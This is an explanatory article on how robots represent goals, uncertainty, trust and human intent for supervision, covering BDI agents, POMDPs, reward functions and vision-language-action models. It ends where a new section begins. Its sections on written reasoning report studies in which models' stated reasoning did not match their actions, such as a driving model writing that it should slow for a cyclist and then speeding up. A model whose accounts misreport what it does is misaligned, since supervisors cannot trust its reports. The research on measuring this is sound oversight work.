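# How robots represent goals, uncertainty and human intent so that people can supervise and trust them

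## What must a robot represent before a person can supervise it?

Human-robot teaming is the study and design of work that people and robots do together. It deals mostly with autonomous agents, which choose their own actions towards a goal without a command for each step. A person who works with such a robot usually supervises it, meaning that they monitor what it does and can redirect, correct or stop it. How well they can supervise it depends a good deal on what the robot's software represents, that is, on what it stores or computes about its goal, the limits of its own knowledge and the person.

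A table-clearing task illustrates most of the difficulty. A robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. Once the arm starts towards an object, the person watching can stay put or intervene. To intervene is to take over or stop something the robot has begun, which here means picking up the object first. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues devised the task for experiments on planning around a person's trust, and scored every outcome (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2018).

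| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops the object | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in and clears it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dropped bottle carries no penalty because the person can pick it up again, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks. The robot's success scores higher than the person's intervention because it saves the person effort. The robot earns 8 points for a perfect run.

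These scores represent the robot's goal. The instruction to clear the table is not enough, because it gives no reason to treat the glass differently from a bottle. But the scores are somebody's guess at what the person wants, and the guess can be wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by telling each participant the scores beforehand. In a kitchen, nobody tells the person the scores, and someone still drinking from the glass would rather the robot left it alone.

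Human intent is the goal or preference behind a person's actions and words. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes intent from a plan because intent specifies the goal but not how to reach it. Even people trained to convey intent often fail to do so. Holder recounts a field experiment in which battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of their intent, and the company commanders under them then had to respond to a change in the situation. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of 32 responses matched what they had meant, and that six of those 17 were not very good matches. Officers who had worked together for longer did not do significantly better. A robot that infers a goal from a short spoken request has less information than these officers, who shared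 a doctrine and a professional vocabulary, so its supervisor has reason to check which goal it inferred.

The robot also has to represent its uncertainty, for example about whether the glass is wet or the arm's grip will hold. Without some measure of that uncertainty, it can't warn the supervisor or determine when it would be better to hand over control.

The robot must also represent the person, whose next move determines whether the arm finishes its task. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot has to interpret the people around it and also make its own goals and intentions clear to them. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the case for keeping the two abilities together is plausible. Without a model of the viewer, a robot that displays its goals may explain too much or at the wrong moment.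 People may also trust a robot more than they should if it reads them well but doesn't show them what it intends to do.

### Trust and reliance

Whether the person steps in depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which at the table means staying put while the arm moves. An operator may trust a machine and still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

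The scores also show how a person's actions can be a poor guide to their trust in the robot. Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds. If the person lets it reach for the glass, the expected score is 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9, against 0 for intervening, so not intervening is better only when p is above 0.75. For the can, the expected score is 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4, which is positive only when p is above about 0.67. For a bottle it is p, so even a person who is sure the robot will fail loses nothing by letting it try. Letting the robot take a bottle is therefore very weak evidence of trust, much weaker than letting it take the glass.

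Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust, or under-trust, when it falls short. They add that trust can be more or less specific. If a robot arm grips plastic well and thin glass badly, someone with well-calibrated, specific trust would leave the plastic bottles to the arm and pick up the thin glass themselves.

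Chen and colleagues observed under-trust in one of their studies. The robot could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it on its way to the wine glass because they feared the glass would fall and break. Each time they intervened, they gave up 3 of the 8 points. Over-trust would occur if the arm succeeded with glasses only 60% of the time, but a person who had just watched it move three bottles safely believed the rate was 90%. That person would expect to gain 12 × 0.9 − 9 = 1.8 points by not intervening, but would actually lose 1.8 points on average.

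Trusting automation too much or too little has caused problems outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

Some miscalibration does no harm. A person who puts the arm's success with glass at 80% when it is really 99% is still right not to intervene. An error affects the score only if it puts the person's estimate on the wrong side of the break-even point, which moves with the stakes. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) makes the related argument that, in search and rescue with robots, the trust a team needs changes during a mission, so a level that suffices for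 one task may be too low for the next.

A robot's success rate gives a supervisor only part of the information that supports trust. Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Watching a robot move three bottles safely gives a person evidence of performance only, so they still have to guess whether a grip that holds a plastic bottle will hold a thin stem. Lee and See also cite research on personal relationships, in which trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. If the same is true of robots, an explicit goal or probability is useful for building trust as well as for control, because a designer can show it to the supervisor.

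### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In supervisory control, a machine with its own sensors, motors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied this arrangement in remote-controlled underwater vehicles, and its ten-step scale for dividing a decision between person and computer is still the usual reference. On the lowest step, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action, then carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Near the top, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all. The table-clearing arm is at the veto step, and the person can stop it during the seconds it takes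 to reach for an object. One step lower, it would need the person's approval before clearing each of the five objects.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The arm could find the objects and estimate its grip by itself but leave the decision about the glass to the person. The level can also change. Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree before a mission on when a robot should move between full autonomy, supervised autonomy and remote control. In their example, a robot must either keep watching a building or help a civilian to leave, and they think it should pass that choice to a human teammate.

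### The goal as a decision problem

A Markov decision process, or MDP, turns the robot's goal into something it can compute with. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- S, the set of states. At the table a state records what remains: zero to three bottles, the can or no can, the glass or no glass. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states.
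- A, the set of actions: reach for a bottle, for the can or for the glass.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward that the robot can expect at once from action a in state s. Here it comes from the scores.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. Chen and colleagues let the person act as well as the robot, by staying put or intervening, so the next state and the reward depend on both their actions.

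A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The best policy maximises the total reward over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V of a state under that policy satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead.

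Suppose the arm never fails, the person never steps in and γ is 0.9. Taking the glass first, then the can, then the bottles is worth about 7.0 points, and the reverse order is worth about 6.1. So a robot that leaves the person out of its model reaches for the glass first, which is the move most likely to alarm someone who has never seen it work. The robot's calculation is correct, but the state it uses doesn't include the person's doubts.

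### Uncertainty as a belief state

An MDP assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Since the robot cannot observe the state directly, it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Its policy maps belief states to actions.

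After each action and observation the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum now runs over the states s in which the robot might have been. The sum predicts where the action has led, the factor O weights each candidate state by how well it accounts for the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

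Suppose that the glass may be dry or wet. The arm lifts a dry glass successfully 95% of the time and a wet one 40% of the time, so reaching for it is worth 12 × 0.95 − 9 = 2.4 points if it is dry and 12 × 0.4 − 9 = −4.2 if it is wet. Leaving it for the person is worth 0. At first the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to "dry". It then looks with a camera whose reading is right 85% of the time, the same accuracy that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give to an agent that listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. Looking does not change the glass, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was. If the reading is "dry", then

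b′(dry) = (0.85 × 0.6) / (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.51 / 0.57 ≈ 0.89.

Before the robot looked, reaching for the glass was worth 0.6 × 2.4 − 0.4 × 4.2 = −0.24 points, so it was better to leave it. After the camera read "dry", reaching was worth about 1.7 points. If it had read "wet", the probability of "dry" would have fallen to about 0.21, and the robot would have left the glass to the person. The camera reads "dry" 57% of the time, so the chance to look first is worth about 0.57 × 1.7, or 0.97 points. The robot should look first unless looking loses more points than that.

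Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so the same calculation ranks both. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down at a junction to learn what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

The example also shows why the robot needs the whole distribution, not just its best guess. At a probability of 0.6, "dry" is the most likely state, but a robot that acted on that alone would reach for the glass and lose points on average. Reaching gains points on average only when the probability is above about 0.64. A supervisor who sees the arm pause over the glass might think it is a fault, and a display that read "glass: dry" would add to the confusion. Showing the probability alongside the penalty for a breakage would explain the pause.

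When an action changes the world, the prediction step also matters. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells, with the goal in the third. The robot starts with a belief of one third for each of the other cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

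A robot can also represent a person's trust or intent as a hidden part of the state. In Chen and colleagues' model, the robot sees the table perfectly but has to infer the person's trust from whether they stay put or intervene. The choice of hidden variables matters because Bayes' rule can only spread probability over the states that the designer has listed. Someone who snatches a glass away from the robot's arm may distrust the arm or may want another drink. If the model includes trust but no other explanation, the robot will attribute the action to distrust, and may then try to prove its skill to a person who never doubted it.

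A richer state also takes more computing time. Adding seven levels of trust increases the table's 16 states to 112, while Lauri and colleagues recommend exact methods that plan in advance for problems with up to a few dozen states. Larger problems need approximations, so the policy a supervisor watches is usually near-optimal at best.

### The robots in question

Robots represent goals, uncertainty and people in very different forms. Symbolic architectures store goals and plans as explicit statements. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family, an agent's intentions are the plans it has committed to. Decision-theoretic planners store rewards and probabilities, as in the table example. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its designers need not specify a goal or a belief state, and whatever plays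 that role inside the network is hard for a supervisor to read. A language model can fluently describe what the robot is doing, but Mazzola and colleagues warn that the description may not reflect the reasoning behind the behaviour. Some robots combine these forms, using an explicit planner to choose the task and a learned controller to move the arm.

People work with robots of these kinds in factories, hospitals, vehicles and armed forces. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), lists defence, healthcare and industrial automation among the main areas, with robotic surgical assistants as one example. The robots' autonomy varies widely. Webb and Hunt (2026) describe existing robots for hazardous work such as search and rescue as teleoperated, and treat autonomy as the next step. Research on supervising autonomous robots is therefore ahead of their use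 in such work, and much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks about as simple as clearing a table.

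## How does a robot represent what it is trying to do?

The scores in the table-clearing task are one way to give a robot a goal. A designer can also attach the goal to prewritten plans, keep it in the memory of a larger cognitive architecture, or give it to a neural network as a typed sentence. The choice affects what a supervisor can read while the robot works, what they can change, and what anyone can verify before the robot moves.

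| Form of the goal | What a supervisor can read | What they can change | What anyone can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent: a goal with prewritten plans | The goal, the plan and the condition that selected it | One plan or goal at a time | Which plan the agent will choose, given its beliefs |
| Cognitive architecture: a goal inside a model of memory and reasoning | The goal and the stored knowledge behind it | Goals, rules and stored facts | How the agent reached a decision, from its records |
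| Reward function: numbers for outcomes | The numbers, but not the behaviour they produce | The numbers, with effects that are hard to foresee | Whether a policy earns the most reward in a model of the task |
| Learned model: an instruction in words | The instruction and any written reasoning | The wording | How often the robot succeeds in tests |

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from philosophy. In the 1980s Michael Bratman argued that people's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions, which directly cause their actions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rao and Georgeff applied this idea to software, building on the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first working BDI programs. Rao and Georgeff also developed a formal logic for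 beliefs, goals and intentions.

The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's view of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are states of the world it aims for, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has chosen to pursue, and these must be consistent with each other. In most BDI agents, a programmer writes the plans in advance and the agent chooses among them.

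Separating intentions from desires gives the agent some stability. Nowaczyk (2025) explains in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that an agent that has committed to a plan keeps to it while the conditions hold, which makes its behaviour more predictable. For example, once an arm has started moving towards the fish can, it will not switch to a bottle just because a small change in the camera image makes the bottle look slightly better.

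AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, turns the model into a cycle. Each plan has a triggering event, a context condition and a body, which is a list of steps. The agent then repeats the following:

1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors. Every change of belief and every new goal counts as an event.
2. It picks one event and collects the plans whose trigger matches it.
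3. It discards any plan whose context condition is false according to its beliefs.
4. It adopts one of the remaining plans. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If the event came from a step of an existing intention, the plan goes on top of that intention and has to finish first.
5. It carries out one step of one intention. The step may be a movement, or it may be a sub-goal, which creates a new event for a later cycle.

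Four plans are enough to let the table-clearing robot deal with the wine glass.

| Plan | Triggering event | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New goal: clear the glass | The glass is dry | Achieve "glass in gripper"; carry it to the tray; let go |
| B | New goal: clear the glass | No belief that the glass is dry | Tell the person that the glass is theirs |
| C | New goal: glass in gripper | The gripper is empty | Move to the stem; close the gripper |
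| D | The belief "the glass is dry" disappears | The robot intends to clear the glass | Drop that intention; withdraw the arm; set the goal again |

A belief in AgentSpeak is either present or absent, so some software has to convert the robot's probabilities into beliefs. Reaching for the glass gained points on average only when the probability that it was dry was above about 0.64. Suppose the vision software adds the belief "the glass is dry" when the probability is above that threshold and removes it when the probability is below.

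The camera reads "dry", which raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.89, and the agent adds the belief. The goal of clearing the glass arrives as an event. Plans A and B both match it, but only A's condition is true, so the agent adopts A. The first step of A is a sub-goal, getting the glass into the gripper. This triggers plan C, which goes on top of A, and the arm starts to move. Then the camera reads "wet". If the two readings are independent, they cancel out and the probability returns to 0.6. The agent removes the belief, which triggers plan D. The agent then drops plans A and C, withdraws the arm and sets the goal again. Now only plan B applies, and the robot leaves the glass to the person.

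Without plan D, the arm would have kept going. AgentSpeak tests a context condition only when it adopts a plan, so a supervisor who read "the glass is dry" in plan A could wrongly assume that the robot would stop if the glass turned out to be wet. Rao's original language had no instruction for dropping an intention, but Jason, a widely used later version, added one.

A supervisor can learn a lot from such an agent's records. Zuppiroli and colleagues list 18 questions that a description of a BDI agent should be able to answer, including which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention serves and what triggered the change. All of these have definite answers for the abandoned glass. The supervisor can also change the robot's behaviour precisely, for example by deleting plan A, which stops it from ever picking up the glass without affecting how it handles the cans and bottles.

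*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies the same idea to a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. In one example, the rover is heading for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. Because a BDI agent made the choice, the system has a record of the belief and the rule behind it, and can use them to explain the change to an operator who asks. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a spot too close to a drum. The software would then test the instruction without moving the rover and report which rule blocked it. The paper proposes the architecture with worked examples but no built system, and the examples don't show whether such explanations help people.

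The proposal also relies on model checking, in which software examines all the possible runs of a program for violations of a stated property. A tool for the BDI language Gwendolen can check the same code that the robot will run. Luckcuck and colleagues' sample property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Proving this property establishes only what the agent will believe, so the rover could still be somewhere else. Similarly, a proof that the arm never reaches for a glass it believes to be wet doesn't prevent it from reaching for a wet glass that the camera has misread as dry. The belief also doesn't show whether the probability behind it is 0.65 or 0.99.

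### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes intended to support many kinds of thinking. Designers add the knowledge for a particular job. Several of these architectures began as theories of the human mind, and each handles goals differently.

Soar keeps the current situation and goal in a working memory. Rules propose possible actions, called operators, and other rules rank them. If the rules can't settle on one, Soar creates a sub-goal to resolve the deadlock. At the table, a Soar robot with no preference between the can and the glass would create a sub-goal to choose between them. ACT-R/E, which adapts the psychological theory ACT-R for robots, holds its current goal in a buffer with room for one item and applies one rule at a time. DIARC runs perception, language and action in parallel, and a goal manager coordinates them. It can learn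 a new action from a single instruction and can refuse a command.

*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025), which presents a newer architecture, describes the drawbacks of all three. Soar has clear, structured decisions, but developers must do a lot of manual work to connect it to sensors and motors. ACT-R's cycle follows human timing, which can be too slow for controlling a robot. DIARC is flexible, but hard to configure and debug. These are a competitor's judgements, made without testing the four systems side by side. The complaint about connecting symbols to sensors is old, however, and also applies to HARMONIC.

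HARMONIC has two layers. The strategic layer keeps an agenda of goals, each linked to one or more scripts, which are general descriptions of how to do a task. The robot makes a plan by filling in a script with the details of the situation. According to Oruganti and colleagues' project page, it can also reason from first principles when it needs to. The tactical layer moves the robot using behaviour trees, which are branching sets of checks and actions that the robot runs through in order. In this layer, collision avoidance comes before any command from the strategic layer.

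In one demonstration, a ship's mechanic tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot infers that the team needs to fix the engine, so it adds "diagnose the problem" to its agenda. It finds two possible causes in its stored knowledge, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and gives each a value of 0.5. When the mechanic later asks for a new thermostat, the robot finds that its plan requires details it doesn't have. It searches for a plan to get them and finds one that involves asking a teammate, which it carries out. Throughout, a screen shows the agenda and an English version of the robot's reasoning.

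A supervisor could learn much more from that screen than from a success rate. But Oruganti and colleagues evaluated only two proof-of-concept systems, and did so qualitatively. They also labelled objects with QR codes that gave the robot each object's features, so the demonstrations avoided much of the difficulty of recognising objects. They state that people can trace every decision down to individual motor commands, but that would be harder if a branch of the behaviour tree handed control to a neural network, which the design allows.

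### Agents that change their own goals

The mechanic only described a symptom, and the robot formed the goal of diagnosing it. This is an example of goal reasoning, in which an agent forms, suspends and replaces its own goals. In one common scheme, goal-driven autonomy, the agent notices a difference between what it expected and what it observes, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and ranks that goal against those it already has. If the can of fish leaked oil while the robot was clearing the table, the robot might stop clearing, wipe up the oil and then resume.

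This is useful when nobody can list every problem in advance, but it makes supervision harder. A person who asked for a clear table and then sees the robot's arm fetch a cloth may think something has gone wrong and stop the robot, unless it displays its current goal.

Nowaczyk suggests three controls on an agent's intentions. A filter decides whether a candidate goal may become an intention, for example by requiring a person's approval. A monitor checks whether the situation still supports the intention. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent may reconsider its intentions. An agent is hard to predict if it reconsiders constantly, but if it rarely does, it may continue with a plan that no longer makes sense.

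### Goals as rewards

A reward function is very compact. Nine numbers describe the whole goal of the table-clearing task, and a planner can use them to weigh risks, which AgentSpeak's conditions don't allow. However, it is hard to work out what behaviour the numbers will produce.

For example, none of the nine numbers concerns the order of the objects. The robot that never failed reached for the glass first only because of the discount factor. With a factor of 1, every order would be worth 8 points. A supervisor couldn't tell from the scores why the robot chose the glass first.

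Changing the numbers can be just as confusing. Suppose the arm succeeds with the glass 95% of the time and the supervisor wants it to leave the glass alone. Even if the supervisor doubles the penalty for a breakage from 9 to 18, the arm still reaches for the glass, because reaching is worth 3 × 0.95 − 18 × 0.05 = 1.95 points on average and leaving it is worth 0. The penalty would have to exceed 57 to change the robot's behaviour. In the BDI version, the supervisor would delete plan A.

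For a task with 16 states, software can compute the best policy and list the action it takes in each state for a supervisor to inspect. The computation verifies that the policy is best for the reward, but it can't show whether the reward left something out.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) shows an omission of this kind in driving models that write down their reasons before they choose a path. The researchers trained one version with a reward for staying close to the path an expert driver took. A passenger or safety driver would also want the stated reasons to fit the scene and the manoeuvre, but apart from a check on format, the reward did not cover the text. On about 20,000 unseen scenes, the share of outputs that were consistent from the description of the scene through to the path rose from 27.7% before this training to 43.4%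 after it, so most were still inconsistent. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share to 61.4%, but the average error in the path grew by about 4%.

### Goals as text

People can also state a goal in ordinary language. A planner based on a large language model (LLM) breaks an instruction into steps and picks a ready-made skill for each, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements directly. A supervisor can read and rewrite the goal without programming, but neither design guarantees that the robot's movements will follow the text.

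A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns p(a | v, l), the probability of each action a given the image v and the instruction l. If every scene in the training data goes with one task, the image alone is enough to predict the action, so the model can do well in training by learning p(a | v) and making almost no use of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a model without instructions. That model succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. The result is partly due to test scenes that closely resembled the training scenes, but a supervisor who watched the model succeed many times could have wrongly concluded that it was following instructions.

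*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with a string of random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movement. When the test removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

Newer models do respond to some words. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions to two current VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and traced the effects inside the networks. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to changed direction words. They reacted much less to rephrasing, as a user would want, but also much less to the names of objects that weren't there, where a user would want a stronger reaction.

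A supervisor often wants to correct how a robot does a task, not the task itself, for instance by telling it to hold a glass by the stem. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current vision-language-action models are limited at following instructions of this kind, including models designed to follow instructions better. *RoboFollow* (2026) found two causes. The part of the model that interprets images and language often misinterpreted the scene, and even when it interpreted it correctly, the part that produces movements often failed to act accordingly, so a robot that correctly answers questions about the glass may still mishandle it.

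### Written reasoning before action

One response is to have the model write out its reasoning before it moves. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a VLA that, before producing an action, restates the task, lists the steps of a plan, chooses the current step, names a simple movement such as "move left", and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions, its success rate was 28 percentage points higher than the same VLA's without the reasoning. The reasoning slows the robot down, because the model has to generate about 350 units of text and action at each control step instead of seven.

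The VLA's text may not describe what determines its movements, because it was trained on explanations written after the tasks were recorded. Other models detected the objects in the recordings, and a language model wrote a plan and explanations to fit the movements. Nobody asked the people who demonstrated the tasks why they moved as they did, so the VLA learned to write plausible accounts of movements.

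The mathematics leaves room for the same doubt. If o is what the robot observes, z the written reasoning and a the action, the model first generates z from o and then chooses a using both:

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o).

The last factor contains o as well as z, so the action can depend directly on the camera image and bypass the text. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually selects its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it is faithful.

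A simple way to check whether a model's reasoning affects its actions is to interrupt it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forced a VLA to act after only part of its reasoning and measured how far the action differed from the one it produced after reasoning in full. With no reasoning steps, the difference was notably small. The researchers thought this was probably because they had built the model from one that never needed reasoning to act.

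Editing the text is a stronger test because it shows whether the text causes the action. Zawalski and colleagues let people correct faulty reasoning, and success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version on ten simulated tasks with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They changed the objects named in each instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and success fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. Then they kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with what it would have written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks, so the text clearly affected the movement. However, the researchers had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the original rate, and it fell 38 points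 short.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result with the same model. As DeepThinkVLA wrote its reasoning, a second network they had trained predicted whether the reasoning would be correct and, if not, steered the model's choice of words. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78% over 1,509 simulated episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

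Karnik and colleagues also compared what the unsteered model wrote about its gripper with what the gripper did next. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. The cases without movement may be consistent with the text, since the model can reasonably state that it will grasp an object while the arm is still approaching with its gripper open. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the text, and they outnumbered the matching ones.

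The two studies are compatible if the model's written reasoning matters mainly when nothing else identifies the task. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that share one scene, so the image did not reveal the goal, and they gave the model a wrong instruction. Only the reasoning named the right object. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was correct, and better reasoning added little that the model could not get elsewhere. If this reading is right, a supervisor may be able to redirect the arm from the glass to the can by editing the reasoning, but shouldn't expect to open the gripper by writing "open the gripper now".

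### Text that predicts and text that causes

A driving model's text can predict its action without causing it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's planned path ended on the same side as its text stated, using scenes where the text stated a move to the left or right. The path matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, no better than chance.

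They also rewrote the decision in the text and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. They compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked the model's cameras. On the same set of scenes, where AutoVLA's text had predicted its direction well, rewriting the decision moved its path only about 8% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text moved it 19% as far. For Alpamayo-1.5, whose text predicted direction poorly, rewriting the decision moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did.

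AutoVLA's text and path probably agree because both follow from the same images. A safety driver could use the text to predict where the car will go, but could not rely on editing it to steer the car. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to edits, but its text predicts direction poorly. The direction test may slightly overstate this weakness because it uses the path's final sideways position, so a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

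Alpamayo-1.5's text has a better record on braking. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, the model attended to a green light for traffic going straight on while its own lane had a yellow arrow. When they substituted reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned to slow down. Steering the model's reasoning with their second network cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated clips. Across all 888 clips, the rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. So even within one model, a supervisor may have good reason to trust the text about speed but not about direction.

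Training can bring text and action closer, as the consistency reward did, but Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency between them does not guarantee that the action came from the reasoning. If it did, the steps will be consistent with each other, but a model can also produce a perfectly consistent account while computing its action another way. They also edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Their model responded to the hazard in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. A version trained only on the path wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

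### Hybrid designs

If a learned model's text can't guarantee its movements, a designer can surround the model with more predictable components. In Nowaczyk's account of hybrid systems, a generative model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while an explicit architecture adopts, monitors and revises them by fixed rules. In his example of a system that looks after electric vehicles, a language model suggests why a battery is overheating and what to do about it. Other components check the proposal against known faults and limits, and run it in a simulation. The system may issue a command only if the proposal passes these checks, and the command must be reversible. If any check fails, the system takes no action and calls a person.

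Luckcuck and colleagues divide the work in a similar way, using a BDI agent for the main decisions and neural networks for narrower jobs such as recognising objects. At the table, a language model might propose clearing the glass first. The BDI layer would accept this only if its beliefs included that the glass was dry, and would then pass "pick up the glass" to a VLA. The supervisor could read and change both the accepted goal and the condition.

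They still couldn't be sure that the VLA would pick up the glass. Wu, Li and colleagues found in *Do What You Say* (2025) that their model's written plans were correct on all of its familiar tasks, and that most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm picked up cream cheese. To fix this, they generate up to ten candidate movements, simulate the outcome of each and have a separate vision-language model compare that outcome with the plan. The robot carries out the first movement whose outcome matches the plan. This raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks.

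A check on outcomes suits a supervisor better than a check on text because it concerns what the robot is about to do, but it has limits. Wu and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could predict outcomes with a copy of the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The checking model sometimes makes mistakes, particularly about fine contact between gripper and object. And if none of the ten movements is good, the check can't produce a better one.

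### The price of explicit symbols

Explicit goals and plans are valuable largely because they help people supervise a robot. People can inspect them, change one without retraining the rest, and in some languages prove things about them. Agiollo and Omicini worry that builders of agents based on language models are discarding concepts such as goals and intentions as unnecessary, and that this will make complex systems harder to engineer. The experiments on written reasoning give that worry some support, because a sentence that looks like an intention may have little influence on what the robot does. In a BDI agent, the intention determines which step the agent takes next.

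However, somebody has to write all this down. The four plans for the wine glass cover dry and wet glasses, but not chipped ones, full ones or one that a guest is about to pick up. Ten such yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. A programmer needs to know which facts matter, even if not every combination needs its own plan, and a robot in a kitchen will meet cases that nobody considered. Oruganti and colleagues say that HARMONIC's core limitation is the need to expand its knowledge. Learned models get much of this breadth from their training data, and Zawalski and colleagues' VLA could attempt tasks with objects it had never handled.

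Oruganti and colleagues also argue that their approach avoids the hallucinations and opacity of learned models, but they have not yet compared the two experimentally. Explicit symbols are easiest to justify where the list of goals is short and mistakes have serious consequences, as in a nuclear store. In a home, writing the knowledge by hand would probably take too much work without help from a language model. Oruganti and colleagues already use language models to speed up this work. That shifts some of the human effort from writing plans to checking them, and a person who approves hundreds of drafted plans may miss one that lacks a rule for abandoning a bad idea.

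## How does a robot work out what a person wants?

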